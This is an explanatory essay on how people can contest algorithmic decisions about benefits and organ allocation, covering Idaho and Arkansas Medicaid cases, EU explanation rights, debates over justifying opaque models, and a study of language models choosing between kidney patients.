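For a woman the court calls K.C., the spreadsheet started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before the other adjustments. Courthouse News reports that the state had cut its benchmark budget from $54,965 to $24,476. The state changed other parts of the formula at the same time, so the size of that cut does not show how much any one person lost.

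A recipient or a relative could have followed this sum and seen its premises if it had not been secret. Some of those premises were open to dispute. People of K.C.'s age may have cost less to support in the past, but whether the state should therefore give her less is a value question.

After the court blocked the cuts, the department asked it to approve a notice that included each person's spreadsheet. The judge, B. Lynn Winmill, compared two years of spreadsheets for K.S. and could not work out why her budget had fallen by $8,668.41 when her needs appeared unchanged. Winmill rejected the notice because a Medicaid regulation requires the state to give reasons for a reduction, and because *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court decision, requires that people facing the loss of a benefit learn enough to challenge both the facts and the way officials applied the law to them.

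The department objected that explanations would require two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and perhaps a new database costing millions. A former assessor estimated that listing and explaining the changes would take half an hour or less per person. Winmill required the notice to cover both changes in the person's circumstances and system-wide changes, such as a lower payment for hearing loss. Lowering that payment is a change of weight, so this part of the order did apply to value premises, but the department only had to report such a change briefly, not defend it.

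The proposed notice also revealed that the department would use a low or high estimate instead of the calculated budget if that budget differed from last year's by more than 25 per cent. Recipients could hardly have guessed this rule. In the notice's example, the formula gives $40,800, and the low and high estimates are $24,000 and $57,600.

| Last year's budget | Difference between $40,800 and last year's budget | This year's budget |
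|---|---|---|
| $62,000 | −34% | $57,600 |
| $52,000 | −22% | $40,800 |
| $32,000 | +28% | $24,000 |

The person in the last row loses a quarter of their budget even though the formula put their needs above their previous budget. If last year's budget had been $33,000, the difference would have been below 25 per cent and they would have received the full $40,800. The notice says that the comparison helps determine whether a budget is sufficient or excessive given the person's past needs. The department was therefore treating past budgets as evidence of need, so someone who had received too little could then receive even less.

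In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld the injunction against the cuts. It held that recipients have a constitutionally protected property interest in their benefits. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* puts the value of the restored assistance at about $30 million a year, for a class of about 4,000 people.

### What the data revealed

The lawsuit also exposed the data behind the formula. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the department started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Hundreds more had an ID number that matched nobody, or an unbelievable entry such as a budget of $24 million. The software used only 733 records, and one region had far fewer of them than its size warranted. The department argued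 that the sample was still large enough. Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested both unknown errors and a lack of quality control.

The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little. Officials had raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered by hand, but the state had abolished that review. The department knew it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not. Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, which violates the constitutional right to due process. He ordered the department to work with the recipients' lawyers on a plan to improve and test the formula.

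Winmill applied the test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide which other safeguards the Constitution required. Under this test, a court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how far a further safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Because the test is about mistakes, it suits factual premises better than value premises. Missing records can make a budget wrong by the state's own standard, but a low weight for hearing loss is not a mistake if the state meant to set it low.

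Winmill did not ask whether the department had chosen the right quantity for the formula to estimate. The records apparently matched each person's assessed needs with the claims Medicaid had paid, so the formula estimated what care for similar people had cost, much like the American hospital software. Winmill also declined to rule that Idaho must ignore its budget limits, so the state could still decide how much to spend in total.

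The court came closest to addressing a value premise when it discussed appeals. Officials could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase from a 2011 state law that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. One programme manager applied it using her own judgment, and people whose requests she refused received no reasons. Under Idaho's regulations, the programme should also promote independence, quality of life and individual choice, but on appeal she considered a worse quality of life only when it led to health or safety problems. Someone who could no longer leave home to see friends might therefore have no grounds for a larger budget.

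Winmill ordered the department to define the phrase in writing and say what evidence would satisfy it. The department could comply by writing a definition that gives no weight to friendship or independence, but recipients would then know which definition to oppose. Many recipients would need help to do so, and almost 39 per cent had no legal guardian or conservator, so the court also required the department to ensure each person had a competent representative before it confirmed a cut.

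### A supplier's secrets

Part of each budget depended on a commercial test of abilities and behaviour, and a difference of a few points could change the budget by thousands of dollars. Recipients could look at parts of the completed booklet but could not copy it or use it at a hearing. An executive of the test's publisher, which owned the copyright, argued that copying would cost the company money and let people prepare their answers. Winmill decided that the risk of error outweighed this harm, since a court could limit access to the relevant pages and forbid people to circulate them.

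The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) allows any person to inspect and copy past, present and future versions of the state's own formula, along with the software, the underlying data (without identifying details) and the assessors' training manuals. It does not cover the publisher's test. The ACLU of Idaho (2023) later reported that a federal judge had refused to let the state keep secret another assessment, which 20 states and the District of Columbia use.

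Publishing the whole formula is especially useful for contesting value premises because it lets researchers and journalists work out which kinds of people lose when the state changes a weight. A recipient who sees only their own spreadsheet can find a wrong entry, but not these wider effects.

### An algorithm that Arkansas had not announced

Arkansas pays attendants to help disabled people on low incomes with daily tasks such as eating and washing. For about 17 years nurses decided how many hours each person received, commonly up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. Nurses could no longer adjust the result.

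According to Midpage's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the people who sued often lost 40 to 56 per cent of their hours. They described going without food, staying in soiled clothing and missing treatments. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)* puts the average cut they alleged at 43 per cent.

The department had published a notice of its new programme rules in late 2015, but the recipients said it never specifically mentioned the new method. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected their hours. It held that the recipients would probably prove that the department had broken the state's law on public notice of new rules, and that money could not repair the harm in the meantime. The Associated Press (2018) reported that a trial judge then barred the algorithm, which covered about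 8,000 people, until the department adopted it properly.

As in Idaho, the rule was simple. People could have seen from a table of tiers and hours how much care the state thought each group should get, and objected before losing any. But the court faulted only how the department had adopted the rule, so the department could fix the problem by announcing the same algorithm.

Recipients testified to Arkansas legislators that the hours of care were inadequate. The public health committees of both houses recommended against the rules, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, but another legislative subcommittee cleared them. The subcommittee's chairman said that the algorithm was "not the system we want". The federal Medicaid agency was one obstacle to letting nurses set the hours again. An official said in an email quoted by the newspaper that the agency would not approve a "subjective methodology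 such as professional discretion". Uniform rules protect people from a harsh or careless nurse, but they also stop a good nurse from giving more hours to someone who does not fit a tier. Federal officials had chosen between these risks for Arkansas, and a court ruling about public notice could not change their choice.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. This right applies even when the decision doesn't involve a public benefit.

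In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract worth €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. CK could not tell what equal weighting meant without knowing the scales. The score the company showed her also suggested very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

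The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be clear enough for her to contest the decision. A company therefore cannot just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, adds that it may be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

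This right can cover value premises, because a weight is part of how a system uses someone's data. Suppose the GDPR applies to the agency that ranks A, B and C, and the agency gives need a weight of 0.6. The agency would have to tell C, who came second, that need mattered most. It might add that C would have won with a need score above about 0.63 instead of 0.4. That would help C if the agency had recorded C's need wrongly.

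It would not tell C that equal weights would have put C first on the same data. The comparison that the Court suggests changes facts about the person and leaves the weights alone. To dispute a value premise, C needs to see what happens when the weights change. C might also want to know why need counts for 0.6, but a company can describe the principles it applied without giving good reasons for them. (Explanation and justification are separate demands.)

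A trade secret does not automatically override the right of access. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data. An expert in CK's case thought CK would need a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers to check what the company had told her. UK liver patients would likewise need other people's records to check their rank.

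Private inspection by a judge is a good way to discover whether a company has misdescribed its system or used the wrong data, but it doesn't deal well with a contested weight. Judges have no special authority on how much need should count against waiting, and the public cannot debate a number that only a judge has seen. The Idaho judgment is better in this respect, though it was easier to justify because the formula belonged to a public agency without competitors.

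### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the software does not decide alone. People can ask the organisation that used an AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems for school admissions, hiring, credit and access to essential public benefits and services, including health care. Article 86 excludes systems for critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

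Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a housing officer who reads a score before choosing a tenant could owe an explanation even if the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions did not apply. But the Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. A points system like the American lung score, in which a committee set the weights, might therefore fall outside Article 86 even though it contains obvious value premises.

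The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An organisation could argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to cover before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which is already in the Act. The applicant's reading seems better, because legislators could have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it, but anyone who uses the right before December 2027 is likely to face a dispute.

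The "main elements" of a decision under Article 86 could include a target variable or an important weight. A hospital might therefore have to tell a patient that its risk score predicted cost. This would reveal the premise that Obermeyer and colleagues needed years of records to criticise. Article 86 does not require the hospital to explain why anyone chose cost, and a hospital that bought the software may not know.

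### Reasons and perceived fairness

Agencies may also want to give reasons because people then accept decisions more readily. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested this in an online experiment with 4,250 people, selected to match the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual nursery place, and a student applying for a master's degree. Participants then read each authority's decision.

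The researchers randomly varied whether a human or a machine had made the decision and which of five versions of the letter announced it. One version gave no reason. Another said only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, which the researchers call a placebo. A third stated general criteria, and the two most detailed versions added either the cause of the decision in that case or what would have changed it. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average compared with no reason.

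| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Criteria and the cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When the decision letter gave no reasons, people rated automated decisions almost 0.6 points below human ones. The gap shrank to 0.21 when the letter said what would have changed the result, and to 0.17 when it gave the cause. In the asylum and university cases, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

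These ratings do not show that the decisions were fair, just as the popularity of a kidney priority does not make it legitimate. Even the placebo, which told people nothing about the case, raised the ratings. When a human had decided on the university place, the detailed reasons raised them no more than the placebo did. The participants also had nothing at stake, and Henning and Langenbach leave open how reasons would work in more contested decisions.

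In the nursery case, the letter with the highest rating told the mother that her chosen nurseries had no places left. It left out the value premise, because it did not say which children had come first or why. A city that put the children of its own officials first could have sent her the same letter. A better test of reasons would be to hide an error or an objectionable priority in some of the decisions and count how many readers found it.

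## Whether an unreadable system can still be justified

The mother in the nursery case learned the cause of the refusal. An agency that ranks people with a complex learned model may be unable to tell them the cause of its decisions. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that the cause matters less than people think. They hold that people ranked by a system should get a justification of how it distributes benefits and harms, and that a reliable system can have one even if nobody can read the system.

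Their argument starts from a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Suppose John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the service will test it. His wish for an easy test explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk. An explanation of a decision should supply motivating reasons, and a justification should supply normative ones.

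### What LIME and SHAP calculate

LIME and SHAP are two leading tools for explaining a model's output after the fact. Suppose a bank's model refuses Steve a loan. LIME runs the model on many slightly altered copies of Steve's record and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The bank can then tell Steve how much his income and debts counted in that formula.

The formula holds only for people similar to Steve. If the bank's true score were the square of income, in units of £10,000, LIME would give a figure of about 2 to someone earning £10,000 and about 6 to someone earning £30,000. These are the rates, per unit of income, at which a small rise in income would increase their scores. Neither person would learn from their figure that the score is the square of income.

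SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint bill. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with Alice and Bob, who share a $20 taxi. If Alice books, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books, his ride costs $15, because he has a worse rating, and adding Alice costs $5. Each person's share is the average of their costs in the two orders, which is (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50 for Alice and (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50 for Bob. SHAP replaces the passengers with facts about a person, and the fare with the gap between that person's score and an average score.

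Babic and colleagues object that both tools rationalise a single result without showing how the model works, so they do not supply the motivating reasons they are meant to supply. They also do not reliably supply normative reasons. Steve may learn how much his debts lowered his score, but not whether they should count that much.

This is a good reason not to present either tool's output as the bank's reason for refusing the loan. The tools can still help auditors look for faults. If SHAP attributes a large share of a patient's score to their postcode, they know to investigate the postcode next.

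### A drug, an appeal court and a red sports car

Babic and colleagues point out that people often trust what they do not understand. Scientists still do not fully know how paracetamol relieves pain, but patients trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. The comparison suits factual premises better than value premises. A trial can show that a painkiller works because everyone agrees that it should relieve pain, but people have to decide what a ranking of kidney patients should achieve before any trial can show that the ranking is right.

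Babic and colleagues' second comparison is with an American appeal court. An appeal judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and checks whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound. The appeal judge may suspect, for example, that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor simply favours the police, but will still review the stated reasons. Babic and colleagues want people to assess algorithms similarly, by asking whether good reasons support a decision, whatever produced it.

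They concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. This exception deserves more attention, because a bribed judge can write a flawless opinion. An appeal court that read only opinions would miss the bribe, so legal systems also require judges to declare their interests and withdraw from some cases. An unreadable model needs a comparable check on what drives its results. There is also a difference in who writes the reasons: the trial judge wrote the opinion under review, but someone else has to write the reasons for a model's output.

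The third example is a simple, open algorithm for managing an organ queue. It gives sensible weights to widely accepted factors, but it also cuts a patient's likelihood of a fair allocation by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who read this rule would trust the algorithm less, so understanding a system does not guarantee trust in it.

That is true, but the example also shows why people want to read such rules. Patients who trusted the algorithm learned they were mistaken by reading it. If the same penalty were hidden in a neural network, they might still trust the system.

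### Tom's place in the kidney queue

Tom, a kidney patient, demands to know why an automated system has placed him low in the queue. Babic and colleagues would answer by comparing his case with other patients' instead of giving him a LIME formula. They would consider how much he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, how well he would cope with surgery and how many years of good health he could expect. They would also check that the system respects moral limits, such as a ban on using race or religion. Someone has to do this moral reasoning, and they doubt that a machine should, because no set of facts determines which ethical principle to adopt.

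Babic and colleagues then describe an extreme queue of 100 people. The first 50 are White, in their fifties and in poor health. The last 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom is 57th, and they find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place. Yet a hospital that puts the sickest first might defend this order, while one that puts expected benefit first would want to reverse it. Even here, whether the pattern is acceptable depends on the value premise behind it.

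They also consider whether a lottery could justify the order. A random draw would separate the two groups this way about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so nobody should believe a hospital that said it had used one. More importantly, this justification depends on how the hospital made the queue. Tom was unlucky if the hospital drew lots, but it wronged him if it ranked people by race and later pointed out that a lottery could have produced the same order. When a justification appeals to a fair process, people need an explanation to know whether that process took place.

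The same is true of another of their examples. A hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. The hospital's reason still holds if the White patients are sicker, but it may fail if the hospital's measure of sickness misses more illness in Black patients. Someone has to find out how the measure works before deciding whether the outcome is justified.

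The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that anyone who already knows which considerations should count has no need for machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that people may know the considerations without knowing their relative importance. A law school might agree to judge applicants only by grades and a test score, and let a system find the combination that selects the most talented students. This works because the school has settled its aim, which makes the best combination a factual question. But a system cannot learn from survival records how much need should count against benefit in a kidney queue, because that is a value question.

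Organ allocation may not need an unreadable system. Babic and colleagues loosely base their example of a black-box organ ranking on the work of Papalexopoulos and colleagues on continuous distribution. But the lung score that came out of that work is a published weighted sum, and machine learning only helped choose the weights.

### A second program that writes the reasons

A more radical view is that a system doesn't need to be transparent if it has algorithmic justifiability, meaning that it helps people understand why its decision is correct. Defenders of this view imagine adding a second program to an unreadable model, trained on moral philosophy and other relevant subjects, to write an argument for each result. The argument need not match how the model reached the result.

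They argue that accurate explanations can mislead, because models often use proxies for what matters. In one of their cases, a model recommends palliative care for Dave, who has late-stage cancer, partly because of his ethnic group. Chemotherapy might give Dave a few more years, but it would cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. His culture centres on food, and he sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy eating. If Dave learns only that the model used his ethnicity, he may reject advice that suits him. A justification would instead be that the side effects of chemotherapy would make it hard for him to enjoy food.

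This is convincing for Dave, who can check the argument against his own priorities and whose choice takes nothing from anyone else. But in Tom's case, the hospital has to justify one ranking to all the patients, whose priorities may differ.

The defenders consider a harder case, in which a bank refuses a loan to Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, and tells him he needed 720. It refuses similar White applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each explanation looks sound on its own. The defenders reply that auditors can discover the bias by comparing the stated reasons across many decisions. They add that reading the model would not settle whether it is fair, because even a fair model may use race, or a proxy for it, to predict repayment in an unjust society.

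The defenders also think that the fairness of the banker's procedure matters more than the fairness of the software's. Suppose a banker requires a credit score of 700 from everyone, but the software has a hidden requirement of 710 for Indian applicants. If no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710, they consider the bank's decisions fair. If an Indian applicant with a score of 705 applies and the software recommends refusal, the banker can see that the stated reason does not apply and approve the loan.

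The banker can catch that error only because the stated rule is simple enough to apply without the software. But a bank with such a rule has little need for an unreadable model. In the earlier example of A, B and C, a second program could write an accurate and relevant letter defending the choice of A by need, B by benefit or C by waiting time, whatever had driven the choice. An auditor would have to infer the system's weights from many decisions, much as researchers did for the Mexican cash-transfer programme, which a single applicant could not do.

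### Why the procedure might matter anyway

Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Just" accuracy?* that fair procedures for allocating scarce medical resources require explainable systems. They are responding to the philosopher Alex London, who claimed that accuracy matters more than explainability in medical AI because doctors already prescribe drugs such as lithium without knowing how they work. Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy helps a hospital get the most benefit from scarce organs, but they think fairness also depends on how the hospital reaches its decisions. They also think people need explanations to detect bias and hold someone responsible.

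The main example is liver transplantation. Many countries rank patients by a formula that uses three blood tests to predict who will die soonest without a transplant. Neural networks may better predict how a particular liver will do in a particular patient, but they do not show how much each fact contributes to the prediction. Designers can leave out ethnicity, occupation and place of residence, but a combination of clinical facts may still carry the same information. A patient could then lose priority because of an excluded trait, and nobody could tell how much it had counted.

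If a network has reconstructed ethnicity from several test results, an explanation that lists those results might not reveal this, because they will look like ordinary clinical facts. Explainability helps most when a person can read the whole rule and ask why each part is there.

Rueda and colleagues are also less strict than their title suggests. They would sometimes allow hospitals to use opaque systems, and they advise more caution when some patients will go without than when a system only decides who gets a bed first. They cite research in which people preferred accuracy to interpretability when the two conflicted in allocating scarce treatments. If a hospital cannot explain the model, they want the hospital to explain why it adopted the system and which ethical criteria guide the allocation. Babic and colleagues could accept most of this, so the remaining disagreement is about whether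 a hospital that gives these explanations has done what fairness requires or has only partly made up for failing to do so.

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, gives a political reason for thinking that something is missing. Danaher separates the worry that organisations collect data in secret from the worry that their systems are too complex for people to follow. The argument about complexity has two premises:

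- legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them;
- growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.

Relying on an unreadable system therefore threatens legitimacy. Danaher compares the result to an Amazon warehouse where software stores goods wherever there is space. The workers know this saves space and time, but cannot find anything without the software's directions.

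Danaher argues that the public needs to know more than a system's purpose, which a defender of unreadable systems might consider enough. Taxpayers who know only that a system looks for likely tax evaders cannot challenge the factors it uses to select them. They need not follow every calculation, but treating them as moral equals requires giving them more than the general rationale. By this standard, it is not enough for Tom to know that the hospital ranks patients by expected benefit.

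Danaher does not conclude that governments should dismantle these systems, because the systems may produce better results than officials do and may be less biased. Volkov (2025) replies in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these obligations in the relevant sense. But this reply does little to justify a hospital's use of a model to rank patients, because the hospital's managers still have obligations to Tom, whether or not the software does.

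Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that an unseen justification is not enough, because power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the public can determine that its holders are using it properly. A government that treated everyone fairly in secret would fail this test, because citizens who cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals do not have an equal relationship with those in power. Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations primarily to the political community, so explaining the system as a whole can be enough, without explaining every decision separately.

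One of Lazar's cases shows how an explanation can expose a bad justification. In the Robodebt scandal, an automated Australian system sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. Recovering overpaid benefits would have sounded like a good normative reason for the notices until an explanation of the system's decisions revealed that it averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied.

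### Publishing the design

Design publicity is a compromise between reading the model and relying on a justification written afterwards. It would make operators publish:

- the system's goals and the moral limits on pursuing them;
- the measures that designers chose to represent those goals;
- the results of tests against those measures, and the data behind them;
- evidence that the operator applies the same rule to everyone.

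The usual illustration is a stadium that scans faces to keep out terrorists. The scanning system's supplier would have to say, for example, that it treats admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Security experts could object that admitting a terrorist is far worse. The supplier has to reveal the choice so that they can dispute it, but it does not have to persuade them.

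Under this rule, the maker of the American hospital software would have had to state that the software measured need by cost, so doctors could have questioned that choice from the start. An agency could likewise disclose a five-year horizon or a weight.

Evidence of consistency is needed because an operator may depart from a design that looks fair on paper. For example, a hospital might allocate a scarce treatment by lottery but make an exception for the head physician's son. Engineers can in principle prove that an operator used the same program for every patient without revealing the program. If the operator retrains the model, patients who apply in different months may face different rules, so the operator should announce and justify the change.

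Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, defends a related idea, system-level justification. Pamuk worries that explanation tools such as SHAP make the public depend on experts, often from the companies that built the system, to interpret them. *Beyond Transparency* argues that officials should instead defend what the system optimises, how well engineers trained it to do so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. Their reasons may be partisan, and citizens can reject them through ordinary politics. Pamuk therefore leaves more to political contest than Binns, who would let people treat an inexplicable result as unjustified by default.

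Both proposals concentrate on what goes into the design and what comes out, and the red sports car example falls under neither. A model could have a worthy goal, a sensible measure and excellent test results, and still have learned to mark down a few patients for an irrelevant reason. Proof that the model is consistent would show only that it marked them all down in the same way.

### What an audit of outcomes would find

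Suppose half the patients in a kidney queue get a transplant each year, and ten patients in the queue drive red sports cars. If the penalty cuts each driver's chance by a tenth, from 50 to 45 per cent, the ten together lose an average of one transplant every two years. The table shows how many such drivers an auditor would have to observe for an 80 per cent chance of detecting penalties of different sizes, at the conventional 5 per cent significance level.

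| Owners' chance of a transplant | Owners needed | Years at ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 780 | 78 |
| 40% | about 190 | 19 |
| 25% | about 30 | 3 |

These figures assume that the owners are otherwise like everyone else and that the auditor thought to ask about cars. Testing every trait does not solve the problem, because an auditor who tests 1,000 harmless traits at the same significance level should expect about 50 false alarms.

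Outcome audits work much better for large groups that someone already has a reason to compare. Obermeyer and colleagues could show a racial gap in the hospital software because thousands of Black patients had scores, and because they compared those scores with health as well as cost. An outcome audit therefore needs enough people in each group and a value premise about which outcome matters.

An auditor who can run the system has a faster method. Lazar recommends comparing two people whose relevant facts are the same but who differ in something that should not matter, such as race. If the car is an input, changing its colour on a single record would reveal the penalty without anyone reading the model. Outsiders rarely get the access this requires.

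The method also can't directly test the effect of the car's colour if the model infers it from insurance payments, because there is no colour entry to change. A penalty that depends on an unusual combination of facts is even harder to find. With 30 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are more than a billion possible records. If a bad premise affects one record in 100,000, a random test of 10,000 records has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

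Babic and colleagues could reply that such a rare premise hardly changes the distribution of benefits and harms, so the system remains justified. That may satisfy someone who cares only about total results, but it does not help the patient who is denied a kidney because of a car. It also fits badly with their own example, because they expect people to stop trusting the algorithm when they learn of the car penalty, even though the penalty would barely affect the overall distribution. So people must want more from a justification than a good pattern of outcomes. They also want to know that the system did not decide their case for a bad reason, and they can have only limited confidence in that if the model is unreadable.

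How much this should count against unreadable models depends on how much less accurate a readable one would be. In Los Angeles, the questionnaire that caseworkers could score by hand predicted harm much less accurately than the model that used about 100 facts about each person. Insisting on the questionnaire would therefore harm people too, because some of those it misses will end up in hospital or die.

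Agencies can avoid part of this choice by using a complex model only for predictions and combining them in a sum with published weights. Tom could then dispute the weight on need, and researchers could compare the predictions with what later happened to patients. A prediction could still contain a rare fault, as the UK's liver score did in how it treated patients in hospital. The agency had at least printed that factor in a table. A neural network trained on the same records might have learned the same pattern, and no table would have shown it for people to question.

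## Language models asked to choose between patients

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can choose which of two patients should get a kidney even though nobody has given them a rule for doing so. Developers train them on text and on examples of good answers. Some developers also publish general principles for their models, but these don't specify how much a patient's age or children should count, so researchers have to infer the value premises from the models' choices. This is easier in one respect than auditing commercial hospital software, because anyone can put thousands of questions to a public chatbot.

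In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They reused questions from the kidney surveys of Freedman, McElfresh, Boerstler and their colleagues to compare the models' answers with people's. They told the models that the transplant almost always succeeds and that a patient who misses out will probably die within a year. Each model then read short descriptions of two patients and chose one.

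### Sixty runs of the same model

The basic test had 14 pairs of patients aged 18 to 90, who had up to two drinks a day and up to two dependents. Nine pairs differed in only one of these attributes. Each model went through all 14 pairs 60 times, with its earlier answers still visible.

People departed from the most common answer in 17.3 per cent of their choices. The models departed from their own most common answers less often, with rates ranging from 0.2 per cent (Llama 3.3) to 6.2 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku). These figures measure consistency, so a model could score zero and still disagree with most people about every pair of patients.

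Dickerson and colleagues also compare a crowd of people with a single model. The people in Boerstler and colleagues' study mostly repeated their own answers too, so a model that gives the same answer 60 times is not so different from one person who has made up their mind. Dickerson and colleagues accept that a model is not a population, but they make the comparison because a hospital that adopted a model would use the same one for every case.

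Suppose 60 out of 100 doctors would give a kidney to patient X and 40 would give it to patient Y. If doctors decide for themselves, patients like Y get some of the kidneys, but if they all follow a model that always picks X, patients like Y get none. A published points system has the same effect, and it has the merit of treating similar patients alike. But patients like Y can read a points system and object to it, while they may never learn that a model has been applying a rule.

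### Age first or drinking first

When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people and picked the younger patient or the lighter drinker. When the patients differed in their number of dependents, GPT-4o, like most people, picked the one with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually picked the one with fewer.

The researchers also ran all 28 comparisons between Freedman and colleagues' eight kinds of patient, 30 times for each model. Every model agreed with people about the top two kinds and the bottom two. They differed mainly on the middle four, where people put age before drinking and many models did the reverse. The table, calculated from the published win rates, shows how often the younger patient won when ages differed and how often the lighter drinker won when drinking differed.

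| Respondent | Younger patient won | Lighter drinker won |
|---|---|---|
| 289 people | 84% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 | 77% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 86% |

Someone who always looked at age first, and used drinking only to break ties, would score 100 per cent on age and 75 per cent on drinking. DeepSeek-V3 came close to this rule, and Llama 3.3 came close to the opposite rule, which puts drinking first. Someone following the age-first rule would choose a 30-year-old who has five drinks a day and a history of cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who barely drinks. People tended to choose the 70-year-old in that case.

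Dickerson and colleagues conclude that people weigh attributes more flexibly than models do. Pooled figures cannot fully support this, because they don't show how each person chose. If half of the respondents always put age first and the other half always put drinking first, the group would score 87.5 per cent on both and seem to balance them, even though no individual did.

The models differed from people most on pairs of patients that Boerstler and colleagues had designed to divide opinion. Most models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours they could work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. They also seldom let having dependents or drinking little make up for a criminal record. A model that disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily mistaken, particularly where the majority is small. But counting working hours brings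 back something like the ideas of social worth that guided the Seattle dialysis committee, and a hospital would have to defend that criterion to a patient who can no longer work.

Some of the models' premises changed with the set-up, so it is hard to say which ones belong to the model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when they could see their earlier answers, but both put age strictly first when the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation. A hospital using either model could therefore reverse that priority by starting a new conversation for each patient. Swapping the order of the two patients changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice in five of the 14 basic pairs, but none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. An audit of a model therefore applies only to the wording and settings that the auditor used.

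The human answers are not a definitive standard for judging the models either. Penn State University's news release on *Who Gets the Kidney?* describes the participants as people "with no specified medical training", although Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) presents the study as a comparison with human doctors. The results do not show whether a transplant team would have agreed with the models.

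### Coin flips before and after fine-tuning

In McElfresh and colleagues' survey, people given the option to flip a coin chose it in 30 per cent of their answers. Most models almost never chose it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so much less than people did. To test whether the wording was responsible, Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". This changed the rate for a few models, but indecision remained rare.

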